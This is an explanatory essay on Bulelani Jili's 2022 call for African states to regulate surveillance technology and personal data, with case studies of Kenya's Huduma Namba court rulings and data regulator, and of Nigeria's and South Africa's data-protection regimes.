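# Bulelani Jili's 2022 call for Africa to regulate surveillance technologies and personal data

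## What Jili argued in 2022

Since the early 2010s many African governments have bought street cameras, facial recognition software and digital identity systems, often from Chinese companies and with Chinese loans. These systems gather personal data on a large scale, and about half of the continent's countries have no general law on what officials may do with it. On 18 July 2022 the scientific journal *Nature* published *Africa: regulate surveillance technologies and personal data*, a comment, or opinion article, by Bulelani Jili, then a doctoral student at Harvard University. In the abstract, Jili argues that cameras and spyware are spreading across the continent without checks and balances, and writes, "Governments must legislate locally to prevent civil-rights abuses."

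Jili is now an assistant professor at Georgetown University in Washington, where his subjects include relations between Africa and China, cybersecurity and privacy law, according to the university's profile *Bulelani Jili*. His interest in African surveillance began at Peking University. He told the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast in *Chinese Technology in Africa* (2025) that he was studying ethnic minorities and state surveillance there, a politically sensitive topic on which he could find little academic material, when research trips to South Africa and Zimbabwe showed him how far Chinese digital equipment had spread. His later work draws on 14 months of fieldwork in Nairobi, described in *The Coded Gaze*, so Kenya is the country he knows best and uses most often in his arguments.

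### Cameras, databases and the law

Smart-city surveillance, which sellers also call a "safe city", links cameras in public places to a control centre and often to software that recognises faces or reads number plates. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, says a typical package has thousands of cameras and a command room from which police can follow people through public space in real time. Starting in 2014, the Chinese company Huawei connected 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic devices in Nairobi, with a command centre serving more than 9,000 police officers in 195 stations.

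To identify someone on camera, police need facial recognition software, which compares the person's face with a database of stored faces. Jili (2022) explains how it works in *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 1 of 6)*, an essay for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. The software finds a face in the picture, then rotates, scales and aligns the image to a standard position. It records qualities such as skin pigmentation, compares the face with those in the database and scores each comparison for similarity. This produces a set of likely matches. Errors can cause harm because a false match may send police after an innocent person and a missed match may shut someone out of a service. Jili adds that the software has been substantially less accurate on dark-skinned faces.

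Surveillance cameras and identity schemes are linked through databases of biometric data, which are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or facial images, that can identify a person. States usually collect these data for identity cards, passports or driving licences. Once police can search the records, they can use a citizen's photograph for a purpose other than the one it was given for. Jili (2023) points out in *A Technological Fix* that in Kenya it is unclear where the images for facial recognition come from or how the state uses them. People cannot ask an office to delete their data if they do not know that it holds them.

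A data-protection law says when personal data may be collected and used, and gives people rights over data about them. A regulator, called a commissioner, commission or information regulator depending on the country, enforces it. *Kenya Must Update its Regulatory Frameworks to Keep Pace with AI* (Jili, 2023) describes the duties under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. An organisation needs a person's consent to process data about them and must have a legally permissible reason. If the processing is likely to endanger people's rights, the organisation must also carry out an impact assessment, a study of those risks made before the system goes into use. Consent offers little protection against street cameras, because people can't refuse to be filmed and still walk past. The rules on purpose and impact assessment therefore matter more for smart-city surveillance, as does any security exemption,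 which frees police or intelligence bodies from some or all of the law.

### From missing laws to repression

Jili starts from how quickly African governments are buying surveillance technology. In a book chapter on Ethiopia and Kenya, *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa*, he puts the number of African states that had contracted with Huawei at 16. In a longer paper, *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, through its DFRLab, he counts about 22 that had contracted with Huawei and similar firms. Governments seldom publish the contracts, so neither figure is firm, but the practice is common by either count.

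This account of the next part of Jili's argument in the *Nature* comment relies on a summary, *Researcher cautions African govts against biometric surveillance without proper legislation*, which the trade news site Biometric Update published the same month. According to the summary, Jili finds that many governments are reluctant to pass data-protection laws at all, that some existing laws are outdated and hard to enforce, and that many states have not ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data protection. A parliament can pass a missing law or update an old one, but enforcement also requires a regulator with staff, money and some power over the police, which another statute may not provide.

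Biometric Update quotes Jili as warning that, without robust checks, surveillance tools "could encourage political repression". He sees the greatest danger in states that have violated human rights before. His concern is reasonable, because a state can use the same cameras to find robbers and demonstrators. In the book chapter, he argues that giving the state more power can lead to unwarranted surveillance even in a democracy such as Kenya, if courts, regulators and parliament do not restrain it.

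From this he concludes that governments must legislate, and do so locally. This is the part of his argument most open to objection, because the state that would write the law also buys the cameras, and the worse its record, the less reason it has to restrict itself. A law restrains such a government only if somebody outside the ministry can enforce it. Jili acknowledges this difficulty in Kenya's case, writing in the DFRLab paper that it remains unclear what authority the country's commissioner has over abuses by the state.

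### The recommendations

According to Biometric Update's summary, Jili wants governments to take four further measures while they work on legislation. He gave a similar list in more detail in his EPIC essay *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (Part 6 of 6)*, dated 21 October 2022, but its fourth item is different.

Both lists begin with impact assessments, and in the October essay Jili says governments must carry them out before using a system. Once a police force has paid for its cameras and connected them to a face database, a regulator who finds a fault is asking it to give up something it already relies on. Jili wants governments to act "at a regional level", which could mean a joint body or every government in the region. He does not say who should write the assessment, whether the public may read it, or whether a bad result would stop the purchase, so a ministry could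 assess its own project, file the report and go ahead. Nor does he mention security exemptions in the essay, though these determine whether the duty applies to the police. He presumably has a binding requirement in mind, since he cites the ruling in which Kenya's High Court ordered an assessment of Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme.

In his 2023 article on Kenya, Jili made one part of the idea more concrete by suggesting that the government require its suppliers to submit their facial recognition software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such products from firms anywhere in the world. Testing would help with false matches, but it would not protect a government's opponents, who have more to fear from software that recognises them correctly.

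Jili's call for experienced staff in data commissioners' offices responds to the complaint that the laws are hard to enforce. In October Jili asked specifically for technical experts. The request makes sense, since a lawyer alone will struggle to work out what a control centre does with its footage. Governments or foreign donors would have to provide the money, but Jili gives no figure for staff or budget. In Nation.Africa's *Tough rules needed on surveillance, data collection in Africa*, Edrine Wanyama, a lawyer at the Kampala-based policy group CIPESA, says that some of the people governments appoint as data-protection experts have never trained in the subject.

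In the September instalment of his EPIC series, *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)* (2022), Jili observed that Kenya's regulator sits under the ministry for information and communications, and that the public therefore does not fully trust it to hold the government to account. Neither list of recommendations addresses the regulator's independence, so an office of engineers who answer to the minister would still meet the recommendation on expertise.

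Public-private cooperation is the vaguest of the proposals. In the October essay, Jili argues that no single body has enough money or knowledge, so government, civil society, universities and companies should work together to build skills and spread good practice. A partnership that gives sellers of surveillance technology a voice in the rules needs some protection against conflicts of interest, but the essay doesn't propose any. Huawei and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telephone operator, built and ran the Nairobi system. In the 2025 podcast interview, Jili said that firms such as Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, lobby African governments over the policies that affect their products. He has also criticised a Huawei executive in Kenya for placing all responsibility for misuse on the police.

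The last item in Biometric Update's list is a shared approach to recommending legislation. In October Jili's last item was instead conferences, training programmes and advisory panels. He moved the drafting work to his point about cooperation, in which legislators and advocacy groups would set up intergovernmental panels to work out how to improve data protection. A shared approach suits small states with few specialists. It also addresses experts' complaint in the Nation.Africa article that most of the new laws come from Europe and elsewhere and do not fit African conditions. Jili hoped that wide consultation would produce solutions suited to each society.

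He does not say whether the panels would produce a model law, a treaty or only advice, or how they would relate to the treaty that already exists. *Bulelani Jili*, an undated interview from Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, gives some of his reasoning. He argues for having both national and regional frameworks, so that data can cross borders while legal duties still apply to it and firms answer for breaches of common rules. Most of that argument concerns trade and companies, and less of it applies to what a country's police may do at home.

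### Who wants the cameras

Jili also reports at some length why governments want surveillance technologies. Kenya cites terrorism, above all the 2013 attack by the Islamist group al-Shabaab on a Nairobi shopping centre, which killed 67 people. South Africa cites high crime rates. Officials also want to manage traffic, deliver services and catch up on digital infrastructure, and the camera systems usually come in a package with data centres and other equipment. Tom Kwanya, a professor at the Technical University of Kenya, told Nation.Africa that surveillance helps to identify criminals, but that he wanted privacy respected as well.

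The evidence that the systems reduce crime is poor. In the August instalment of the EPIC series, *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* (2022), Jili compared Huawei's figures with those of the Kenyan police. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its equipment covered. The police recorded much smaller falls in Nairobi for the same period, and reported crime rose in both Nairobi and Mombasa, the two cities with cameras, in 2017 and 2018. The promised benefit is therefore unproven, though the cameras may not have failed, since crime might have risen further without them and better policing can bring more reports. Few governments seem to be checking. Tony Roberts of the Institute of Development Studies, who co-led a March 2026 study of 11 African countries, said that his team had seen no effort in any of them to measure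 effectiveness. He was quoted in ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command, and the command has its own interest in Chinese exports. The same 11 governments have spent at least US$2 billion on the technology, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026).

People disagree about why African governments buy surveillance tools. In the first EPIC essay, Jili names the researchers Steven Feldstein and Samantha Hoffman among those who hold that China drives the spread of these tools and, with it, the rise of authoritarian government in Africa. American policy institutes also often start their analysis with China's plans. CNAS's *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (2025) describes China's digital projects abroad as part of a strategy to challenge and eventually replace a digital order led by the United States.

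Two years before the *Nature* comment, Jili had taken the other side in *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* (2020), arguing that African demand shapes the spread of these systems. In September 2022 he wrote that they are installed at the request of "local African actors". His best evidence is the book chapter's comparison of Kenya, which opened its telecoms market to competition, and Ethiopia, which kept a state monopoly. Chinese companies worked within both arrangements, which is hard to reconcile with the export of a single political model. Both governments also used suppliers from other countries. Ethiopia bought spyware from European and Israeli firms, and a Japanese company supplied the facial recognition at Mombasa's airport. Jili adds that nobody has produced empirical proof of the coordination between Beijing and its companies that the rival account depends on.

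Demand also depends on price and credit. Huawei charged 20 to 30 per cent less than the Western companies still in the market. China's Export-Import Bank lent US$71 million to extend Kenya's fibre-optic network on condition that Huawei build it. The study of 11 countries found Chinese suppliers in all of them, Jevans Nyabiage reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A city that wants safer streets but is short of money will tend to want whatever the loan covers. Jili grants much of this. *China's Surveillance Ecosystem & The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022), a separate paper of his, covers the supply side, and in the book chapter he concludes that China's professed neutrality does not promote surveillance but creates the conditions for it. His evidence shows that African governments wanted these systems, but it cannot establish how many they would have bought without the credit.

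If Beijing were the cause, the remedy would be export controls and foreign pressure. Victor Ndede of Amnesty International Kenya argues for something close to this in the Nation.Africa article, saying that nobody should sell surveillance tools to states that repeatedly violate human rights. If the demand is African, a government that loses one supplier can turn to another, and only domestic law covers them all. That supports Jili's call for local legislation, but it also further weakens the weakest step in his argument, because it means the legislators' own governments want the cameras.

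### After 2022

In October 2023 Jili appeared to draw back from the call for new law. Closing Kenya's gap, he wrote in the article on AI regulation, "does not necessarily require new legislation", though it would require officials to work out how existing laws apply. Later in the article he wrote that no Kenyan law or policy governs facial recognition, or even ordinary closed-circuit cameras, and that political leaders need to pursue "legislative instruments", either by extending current laws or by drafting a new framework. The two passages are in tension. Most likely, the first concerns AI in general, where officials could already apply Kenya's Data Protection Act, and the second concerns surveillance, where he still saw a gap in the law. If so, he had not changed his mind about countries with no data-protection law.

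Jili's position changed more in the podcast interview of November 2025. He now named a lack of effort to build state capacity as the "root cause" of some of the problems with these technologies. Many data commissioners have too few staff, he said, and in some countries one or two people are responsible for the whole nation's data while the police have "new shiny technologies". He also looked to a different group for help, Western donors, and wanted them to pool their money. African civil servants had told him that they received three separate training programmes from Western partners when they would have preferred a single thorough one.

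Jili had already included staffing on his 2022 list, and in the 2023 DFRLab paper he had drawn on a Kenyan government audit of an earlier camera system in Nairobi that illustrates weak capacity. Officials who travelled to China to learn how to run the system spent the visit inspecting parts. The control room's manual was in Chinese, and most of the cameras in the business district stopped working within months.

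In 2022 Jili treated missing legislation as the main cause of abuse and trained staff as a supporting measure. By 2025 Jili treated legislation as one of several things that a weak state fails to supply or use. Jili still counted the absence of legislation in almost half of African countries as a reason to expect abuse, so the original call for legislation stands. But while the 2022 abstract presents legislation as the way to prevent abuses, on the later view a law with two people to enforce it will prevent very few.

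The later diagnosis also has a weakness, because it attributes misuse largely to a lack of capacity. In the same interview, Jili spoke of Kenyan police turning surveillance technology on Somali Kenyans and of suspicions that they had used it to help suppress protests, and neither sounds like the result of a shortage of skill. More staff would help a commissioner who wants to restrain the police but lacks the means, though they would do much less in a country whose government bought the cameras to watch its opponents, which is the danger Jili had stressed in *Nature*.

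## Kenya: a court enforces the law against the state

Kenya has the cameras that worry Jili and, since 2019, the kind of law he recommends. In October 2021 a judge used that law to stop the government's national identity scheme. The case did not concern the police cameras, which had by then been running for years.

### The cameras and the crime figures

Jili reported in August 2022 that President Uhuru Kenyatta had put the number of working cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa at almost 2,000. Most of them are probably the ones Huawei connected in Nairobi. According to the Edgelands Institute, a research group on urban security, the police operate the control centre, which relies on number-plate and facial recognition. Huawei and Safaricom ran the system, but other companies supplied parts of the wider network. Facial recognition from Hikvision, a Chinese state-owned camera maker, works alongside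 Huawei's cameras in central Nairobi, and technology from SenseTime, a Hong Kong company, powers most of the surveillance tools at the borders.

GISWatch, a review of internet rights, lists complaints about the purchase's cost, secrecy and haste, allegations of corruption, and doubts about Safaricom's technical capacity. Kenya had also just paid about 464 million shillings for the earlier system in central Nairobi, whose cameras soon failed. Another Chinese company, Nanjing Les Information Technology, had won that contract in 2012. Jili adds in his DFRLab paper that the plan contained no data-protection measures and that weak access controls exposed the server to intruders.

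Huawei's claim of a 46 per cent fall in crime covers only the areas its equipment served, while the police figures that Jili sets against it cover all of Nairobi, so both may be correct. Crime could have fallen near the cameras and moved to other streets. It could also have fallen for unrelated reasons, since the 2013 attack on the shopping centre had given the police reason to patrol the city differently. The later rise in reported crime does not show whether the cameras reduced crime either.

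To find out whether the cameras work, the police would have to publish crime counts by district for several years before and after installation, and compare districts with cameras to similar ones without them. Records of how often footage led to an arrest and how often the software misidentified someone would also help. Jili sees a circular problem, since nobody can prove the system's benefit without data that the system itself processes, and Kenya has no means of auditing the data and algorithms.

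### The 2020 judgment on Huduma Namba

The courts have examined the state's use of biometric data in a different project, the digital identity scheme Huduma Namba. The litigation led to two judgments, more than 20 months apart, and only the later one enforced the duty to carry out an impact assessment. In his September 2022 essay, Jili treats the litigation as a single High Court decision, and in a 2023 article he wrongly dates the ruling on impact assessments to 2020.

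Parliament created a national register, popularly called Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"), through an amendment that took effect in January 2019. The register was to be a single source of personal information on every citizen and foreign resident. The amendment's definition of biometric data included fingerprints, iris patterns, earlobe measurements and DNA, and officials could also ask for a person's GPS coordinates. Registration began in March 2019, when Kenya had no data-protection law. By Jili's count, the state collected the fingerprints and facial photographs of almost 40 million people.

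Three organisations went to court, including the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to obtain identity papers. The forum's expert witness, Anand Venkatanarayanan, explained why fingerprints cannot identify everybody reliably. Two scans of the same finger never match perfectly, so the software accepts any match above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is very high, people whose fingerprints have changed with age can register twice, but if it is low, the software mistakes some newcomers for people already registered and turns them away.

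On 30 January 2020, in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others*, three judges of the High Court of Kenya ruled mostly for the government. They accepted that the scheme needed biometric data to identify people, and they found no proof of discrimination against Nubians. However, they struck out the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary. They also agreed that people without papers or usable fingerprints might lose access to services, but thought this called for clear rules rather than an end to the scheme.

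The Data Protection Act came into force on 25 November 2019, after the hearings had ended, and the judges invited the parties to comment on it. The judges found that the Act contained most of the right principles but would protect little until Kenya had a commissioner, a register of data handlers and detailed regulations. They therefore allowed the government to proceed with Huduma Namba only if it first enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework", but they did not order an impact assessment.

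### The 2021 ruling on impact assessments

The government issued two sets of regulations for the scheme in October 2020. Immaculate Kassait took office as Kenya's first data commissioner on 16 November, and two days later the interior minister announced that Huduma cards were ready for distribution. The following week Katiba Institute, which campaigns for the constitution to be observed, and the constitutional lawyer Yash Pal Ghai asked the High Court to stop the cards because the government had not carried out an impact assessment.

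In an impact assessment under section 31 of the Act, an organisation must describe the processing it plans and the purposes, including any legitimate interest it relies on. It must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, and what risks it poses to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned. It must also set out the safeguards and security measures it will use to address those risks and to show that it complies with the Act. Showing that street cameras are necessary would require evidence on crime that Kenya lacks.

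Kassait joined the case and opposed it. She argued that people had to bring complaints to her office before going to court, and asked the judge to let a new institution develop. The applicants replied that she had not shown she even had a desk when they filed. On 14 October 2021, in *Republic v Mucheru*, Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court upheld her objection against Ghai, whose own data were in the register and who could have complained to her. He rejected it against Katiba Institute because, as an organisation, it had no personal data at stake and so no right to use her complaints procedure, but it did have sufficient interest in a matter of public importance.

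Kassait also sided with the ministries on the main question. They argued that officials had finished collecting the data before the Act took effect, and that section 31 created a new duty that could not apply retroactively. Ngaah called her position confusing because she relied on the Act's complaints procedure against the applicants while denying that its rule on impact assessments bound the government.

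Ngaah began from the principle that a statute can apply retrospectively if Parliament intended it to, whether expressly or by necessary implication. According to its preamble and statement of purpose, the Act gives effect to the right to privacy in article 31 of the constitution. That right had existed since Kenya adopted the constitution in 2010, so in his view section 31 of the Act placed no new burden on the state. The usual presumption against retrospective laws protects existing rights, which in this case belonged to citizens. He added that the 2020 judgment had already applied the Act to data collected for Huduma Namba, so the government could not argue the point again.

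The weakest step in Ngaah's reasoning is the claim that section 31 added no new duty. A right to privacy may oblige the state to take care with personal data, but it does not by itself require a four-part assessment. Ngaah could have reached the same result on narrower grounds. The Act's definition of processing includes the use and disclosure of data as well as its collection, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID Card* sets out. The ministry was about to use the data for identity cards a year after the Act took effect.

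But his broader reading may matter for the cameras. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that, on his reasoning, the Act could also apply to information systems that Kenya created between 2010 and 2019, a period that includes the start of Huawei's Nairobi system in 2014. Anyone who sued over that system would still have to overcome any security exemption the police claimed.

Ngaah quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an impact assessment before processing the data or resuming the rollout. He refused to also prohibit the rollout, since the other two orders made that unnecessary. He noted that another bench had annulled the amendment behind the scheme because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate, although the judges in January 2020 had found that the Senate had no role. He did not know whether an appeal was still pending.

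The ministry then carried out the assessment but had not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis. Ngaah's order did not require publication. Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* argues that an assessment should be done at the very start, when it can still stop a proposal whose risks outweigh its benefits. The Huduma Namba assessment came too late to inform the decision to collect the data.

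Katiba Institute raised the same objection to the government's next identity scheme, Maisha Namba. The High Court suspended the scheme in December 2023 while it considered the complaint. It lifted the suspension in February 2024 without settling whether the scheme was lawful, and officials resumed issuing cards.

### What the regulator has done

Courts act only when somebody sues, so routine enforcement depends on the regulator. Kassait told the Kenyan newspaper The Standard in 2021 that her office had initially asked for 50 million shillings and received 11 million, and that it had sought 680 million for the following year. By 2024/25 its allocation had reached 860.3 million, according to its annual report, included in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The office spent almost all of that allocation.

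The office used that money to open three regional offices and fill 12 posts during the year. It is much larger than the one- or two-person offices that Jili described elsewhere in Africa. Seventy-three staff members attended a single training course on computer policy. Two of the three deputy commissioners are certified information systems auditors, with the kind of technical expertise Jili called for in 2022. Keeping such people is harder, and the office lists competition from private employers among its main risks.

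The office received 2,071 complaints in 2024/25 and counted 1,988 as resolved by the end of the year. Only 101 led to a formal determination, so it must have closed most by other means. It reviewed 76 impact assessments and carried out 46 audits and inspections, 31 at public bodies. It missed its target for private companies because some could not afford the accredited auditors. The number of impact assessments suggests that organisations have begun to follow section 31, but it does not measure how many projects the regulator changed or stopped.

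The office's penalties are harder to count, because the annual report contains two sets of figures. The narrative section gives 53 enforcement notices, which order an organisation to correct a breach, and seven penalty notices, while the performance table gives 16 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices. The lower penalty figure is more likely to be correct. In January 2026 Kassait gave cumulative totals that included only 20 penalty notices since the Act began, according to Capital Business's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). If the office had issued all 20 in 2024/25, it would have issued none in any other year. The table may have used a running total.

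The January figures also include 9,061 complaints, 357 determinations, 134 enforcement notices and 184 orders to pay compensation. The system works for individuals with a grievance against a bank or lender. Neither set of figures shows how many actions concerned the police or public cameras, though some may have, since the regulator inspects public bodies.

### Money and independence

Kenya has spent a reported US$219 million on smart-city surveillance, according to CIPESA, which thinks the true sum is probably higher because governments often keep such spending secret. The reported sum is about 31 times the regulator's 2024/25 budget, which is roughly US$7.1 million at the rate used in Jili's DFRLab paper, about 122 shillings to the dollar. This comparison exaggerates the gap in annual spending because the surveillance total built up over several years. But the regulator's budget also has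 to cover oversight of every company and public body in the country, and cameras are a small part of that work.

A further weakness is that the Treasury releases the regulator's money through the State Department for ICT and Digital Economy, and the regulator complains that late payments disrupt its work. This funding route is the tie to the ICT ministry that worried Jili in 2022. The annual report describes the office as independent but also lists promoting the office's independence among its plans.

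The President appoints the commissioner after the Public Service Commission has run a competitive selection. The term is six years and cannot be renewed, which gives the commissioner one less reason to please the government, but a president can still choose somebody compliant. Kassait's term, counted from her appointment, ran until November 2026. The commission opened the search for a successor that August, as allAfrica's *Kenya: PSC Begins Search for New Data Protection Commissioner* (2026) reported, and asked for a master's degree and ten years' relevant experience. The choice of commissioner will matter more to any future case against the police than another budget increase.

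### Guidance and a bill on artificial intelligence

The regulator has started to fill some of the gaps that the judges found in 2020. The judges said Kenya needed rules on how government departments share personal data, and the regulator published a data-sharing code in 2024/25. Such rules matter for facial recognition if the police search photographs that other departments hold.

In the same year it issued a guidance note on biometric data to help organisations comply with the Act. According to the annual report, the note aims to ensure that people understand how a system uses their data, can see the data and can control what happens to it. An employer that scans fingerprints at the door can follow this advice fairly easily. Street cameras would instead need firm limits on which faces the police may search for and how long they may keep the footage.

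The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, tabled in Parliament, would go further. According to CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, it would create an independent AI commissioner who could demand records, audit systems and impose fines. Anyone deploying a high-risk system would first have to assess its effects on human rights. Those who failed to do so, or who misused AI in the public sector, could face a fine of up to five million shillings or two years in prison. CIPIT asks whether the existing data regulator could do the commissioner's job. It also objects that the bill has no clear criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. Without them, a police force could argue that its facial recognition falls outside the strictest rules.

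### Whether the enforcers are the problem

In a CIPESA essay, *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, Brian Byaruhanga argues that another law will not protect Kenyans from the institutions that would enforce it. His main evidence comes from the June 2024 protests against the government's finance bill, when internet connections failed across the country. The Communications Authority denied planning a shutdown, and telecoms companies blamed damage to undersea cables. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights later documented at least 82 abductions and enforced disappearances of people who had organised online.

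Byaruhanga argues that the interior and ICT ministries, the intelligence service, police investigators, the Communications Authority and some network operators work together as a single instrument of the state, so he does not regard these events as lapses. The same bodies, he says, would oversee any AI law. The internet failure is weak evidence for his account, because network monitors confirmed that it happened but not who caused it. The abductions, which were already illegal, are much stronger evidence.

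The Huduma Namba rulings are partial evidence against Byaruhanga's argument. A campaign group stopped a project run by the interior ministry, one of the institutions he names, and it won because the Data Protection Act contained a specific duty that a judge could enforce. In 2020, before the regulator existed, the judges had let the same project continue on conditions. Byaruhanga also wants an independent authority with the power to halt a system or order its redesign, and Parliament would have to pass a law to create it, so he is closer to Jili than his title suggests. They differ over sequence, because Byaruhanga would settle who controls the enforcers before giving them new rules to apply.

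The court record supports Jili's suspicion of the regulator. He based it on the office's place under a ministry, but the 2021 case provides a better reason. When the government ignored the duty to assess Huduma Namba, the official responsible for enforcing that duty argued in court that it did not apply. This was one case from her first months in office, and her procedural objection succeeded against Ghai. She has since inspected dozens of public bodies. An enforcement notice against the police over the Nairobi cameras would be far more convincing evidence of independence, but the published totals do not show whether she has issued one.

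## Nigeria and South Africa: regulators with powers to fine

When Jili's comment appeared in July 2022, South Africa had a data-protection law in force, while Nigeria had only a regulation issued by a government agency. Regulators in both countries have since announced large fines, mostly against companies in Nigeria and against government departments in South Africa. Both countries' data-protection laws contain a security exemption, and what each regulator could do about police cameras depends largely on how that exemption is worded.

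### Nigeria: from a regulation to an Act

Nigeria's technology agency issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation in 2019. The National Assembly had not passed it, which limited its force, according to Recording Law's *Nigeria Data Privacy Laws* (2026). In February 2022 President Muhammadu Buhari set up a Data Protection Bureau to take over the work and draft a statute. At the time of Jili's comment five months later, neither the regulation nor the bureau was backed by an Act of parliament.

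President Bola Tinubu signed the Data Protection Act on 12 June 2023, and the Bureau became the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained*, one reason for the change was that Nigeria needed a new legal framework before it could roll out a national digital identity programme. Kenya, by contrast, had begun registering people for its identity scheme before it had a data protection law.

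The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* declares the Commission independent but gives ministers several ways to influence it. The president appoints the national commissioner on the communications minister's recommendation. The term is five years and can be renewed once, whereas Kenya's commissioner can serve only one term. The minister may also issue general policy directives that the Commission must follow. The Commission's governing council includes a retired judge, one person from the private sector, and four officials, one of whom comes from a law enforcement agency.

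The telecoms regulator and the technology agency each supplied 40 per cent of the Commission's start-up grant. The Commission can also keep the fees and penalties it collects. This gives it some protection if the government cuts its budget, but it also means the Commission gains more money by pursuing companies than by pursuing government offices.

The Commission can order an organisation to stop processing data, compensate the people harmed or hand over its profits. For large data handlers, the maximum penalty is 10 million naira or 2 per cent of the previous year's gross revenue, whichever is greater. Disobeying a compliance order is an offence punishable by up to a year in prison.

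### The fines and the dispute with Meta

Nigeria's largest privacy fine came from its consumer regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, US$220 million in July 2024. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection* lists sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation among the violations. TheCable's *Tribunal upholds FCCPC's $220m fine against Meta* reports that the data-protection regulator helped with the 38-month investigation. In April 2025 a tribunal upheld the fine and, according to FCCPC (2025), sided with the consumer regulator on nearly every contested issue. Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement that September, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

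The Data Protection Commission's own case against Meta concerned the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. In February 2025, after a 17-month investigation, the Commission ordered Meta to pay US$32.8 million and obtain explicit consent for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on what people do online. It also ordered Meta to assess its algorithms' effects on human rights and stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued, arguing that the Commission had denied it a fair hearing. The judge refused to suspend the orders during the case, but the two sides settled before the court ruled on the main claim.

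The newspaper Premium Times obtained certified court copies of the settlement, dated 30 October 2025, and described them in allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The Commission set aside all its orders and gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, agreed to pay the Commission's lawyers, and promised its "best endeavours" to improve its data protection. The data-protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse pointed out that the law already required most of what Meta promised.

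The Commission denies that it cancelled the fine. It told TheNigeriaLawyer that it had reduced the amount, that Meta had paid part of it to the government, and that joint projects had replaced the rest. It did not disclose how much Meta paid. Premium Times found no payment in the settlement apart from the legal fees. Its account is stronger because it is based on the court documents, though Meta could have paid under a separate arrangement.

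One result of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's settlement with Meta is a two-year programme of research, public education and training for data-protection officers, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). The programme goes some way towards the capacity that Jili wanted regulators to have, but Meta, which the Commission may need to investigate again, is supporting the work. The Commission says the settlement leaves its statutory powers intact.

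The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's largest fine against a company operating mainly in Africa was 766.2 million naira, imposed on the pay-television firm MultiChoice. Akintaro reported the penalty in July 2025 in *NDPC fines Multichoice Nigeria N766.2 million for violating NDP Act*. The Commission called the firm's data processing "patently intrusive, unfair, unnecessary, and disproportionate" and said the firm had cooperated poorly with earlier instructions, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NDPC fines MultiChoice ₦766m for data protection violations*. The Commission also fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira, according to ITEdgeNews' *NDPC slams MultiChoice with ₦766m fine for privacy violations*. The two fines total about 1.3 billion naira, less than US$1 million at mid-2025 exchange rates.

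Individuals have also gone to court, with mixed results. In September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify profiling them for advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The company had eight weeks to comply. The ruling restores part of what the Commission gave up in the settlement by removing one of Meta's alternatives to consent. In the same month a court in Delta State dismissed a US$25 million claim against Meta for lack of evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*).

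### The US$470 million camera system

Nigeria has spent more than US$470 million on facial and number-plate recognition, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), which takes the figure from the study of 11 countries. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) traces the money to the National Public Security Communication System, a police network whose contractors include ZTE and Hikvision. Nigeria signed the original contract with ZTE in 2010, so the government committed much of this money long before it had a data-protection regulator.

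Despite that history, the Commission is still responsible for dealing with the cameras, because the Act, like Kenya's, covers the use of data as well as its collection. Yet none of the Commission's best-known cases concerns the police network. Seven months after the Act took effect, *Towards the Implementation of Data Protection Measures to Safeguard Against Surveillance Abuse* (Effoduh, 2024) had already set out the security agencies' surveillance spending and proposed using data-protection law against abuse.

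The Commission has come closest to examining the state's own databases by investigating unauthorised access to the national identity database. But that investigation does not test what happens when the police have permission to search the database for faces.

### South Africa's Act and its regulator

South Africa's Parliament passed the Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013, but its main duties took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. Further provisions took effect in June 2021 and February 2022, according to LawLibrary's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013). The country already had the kind of law Jili was asking for when he made his comment, and the main change since then is that the regulator has begun to impose fines.

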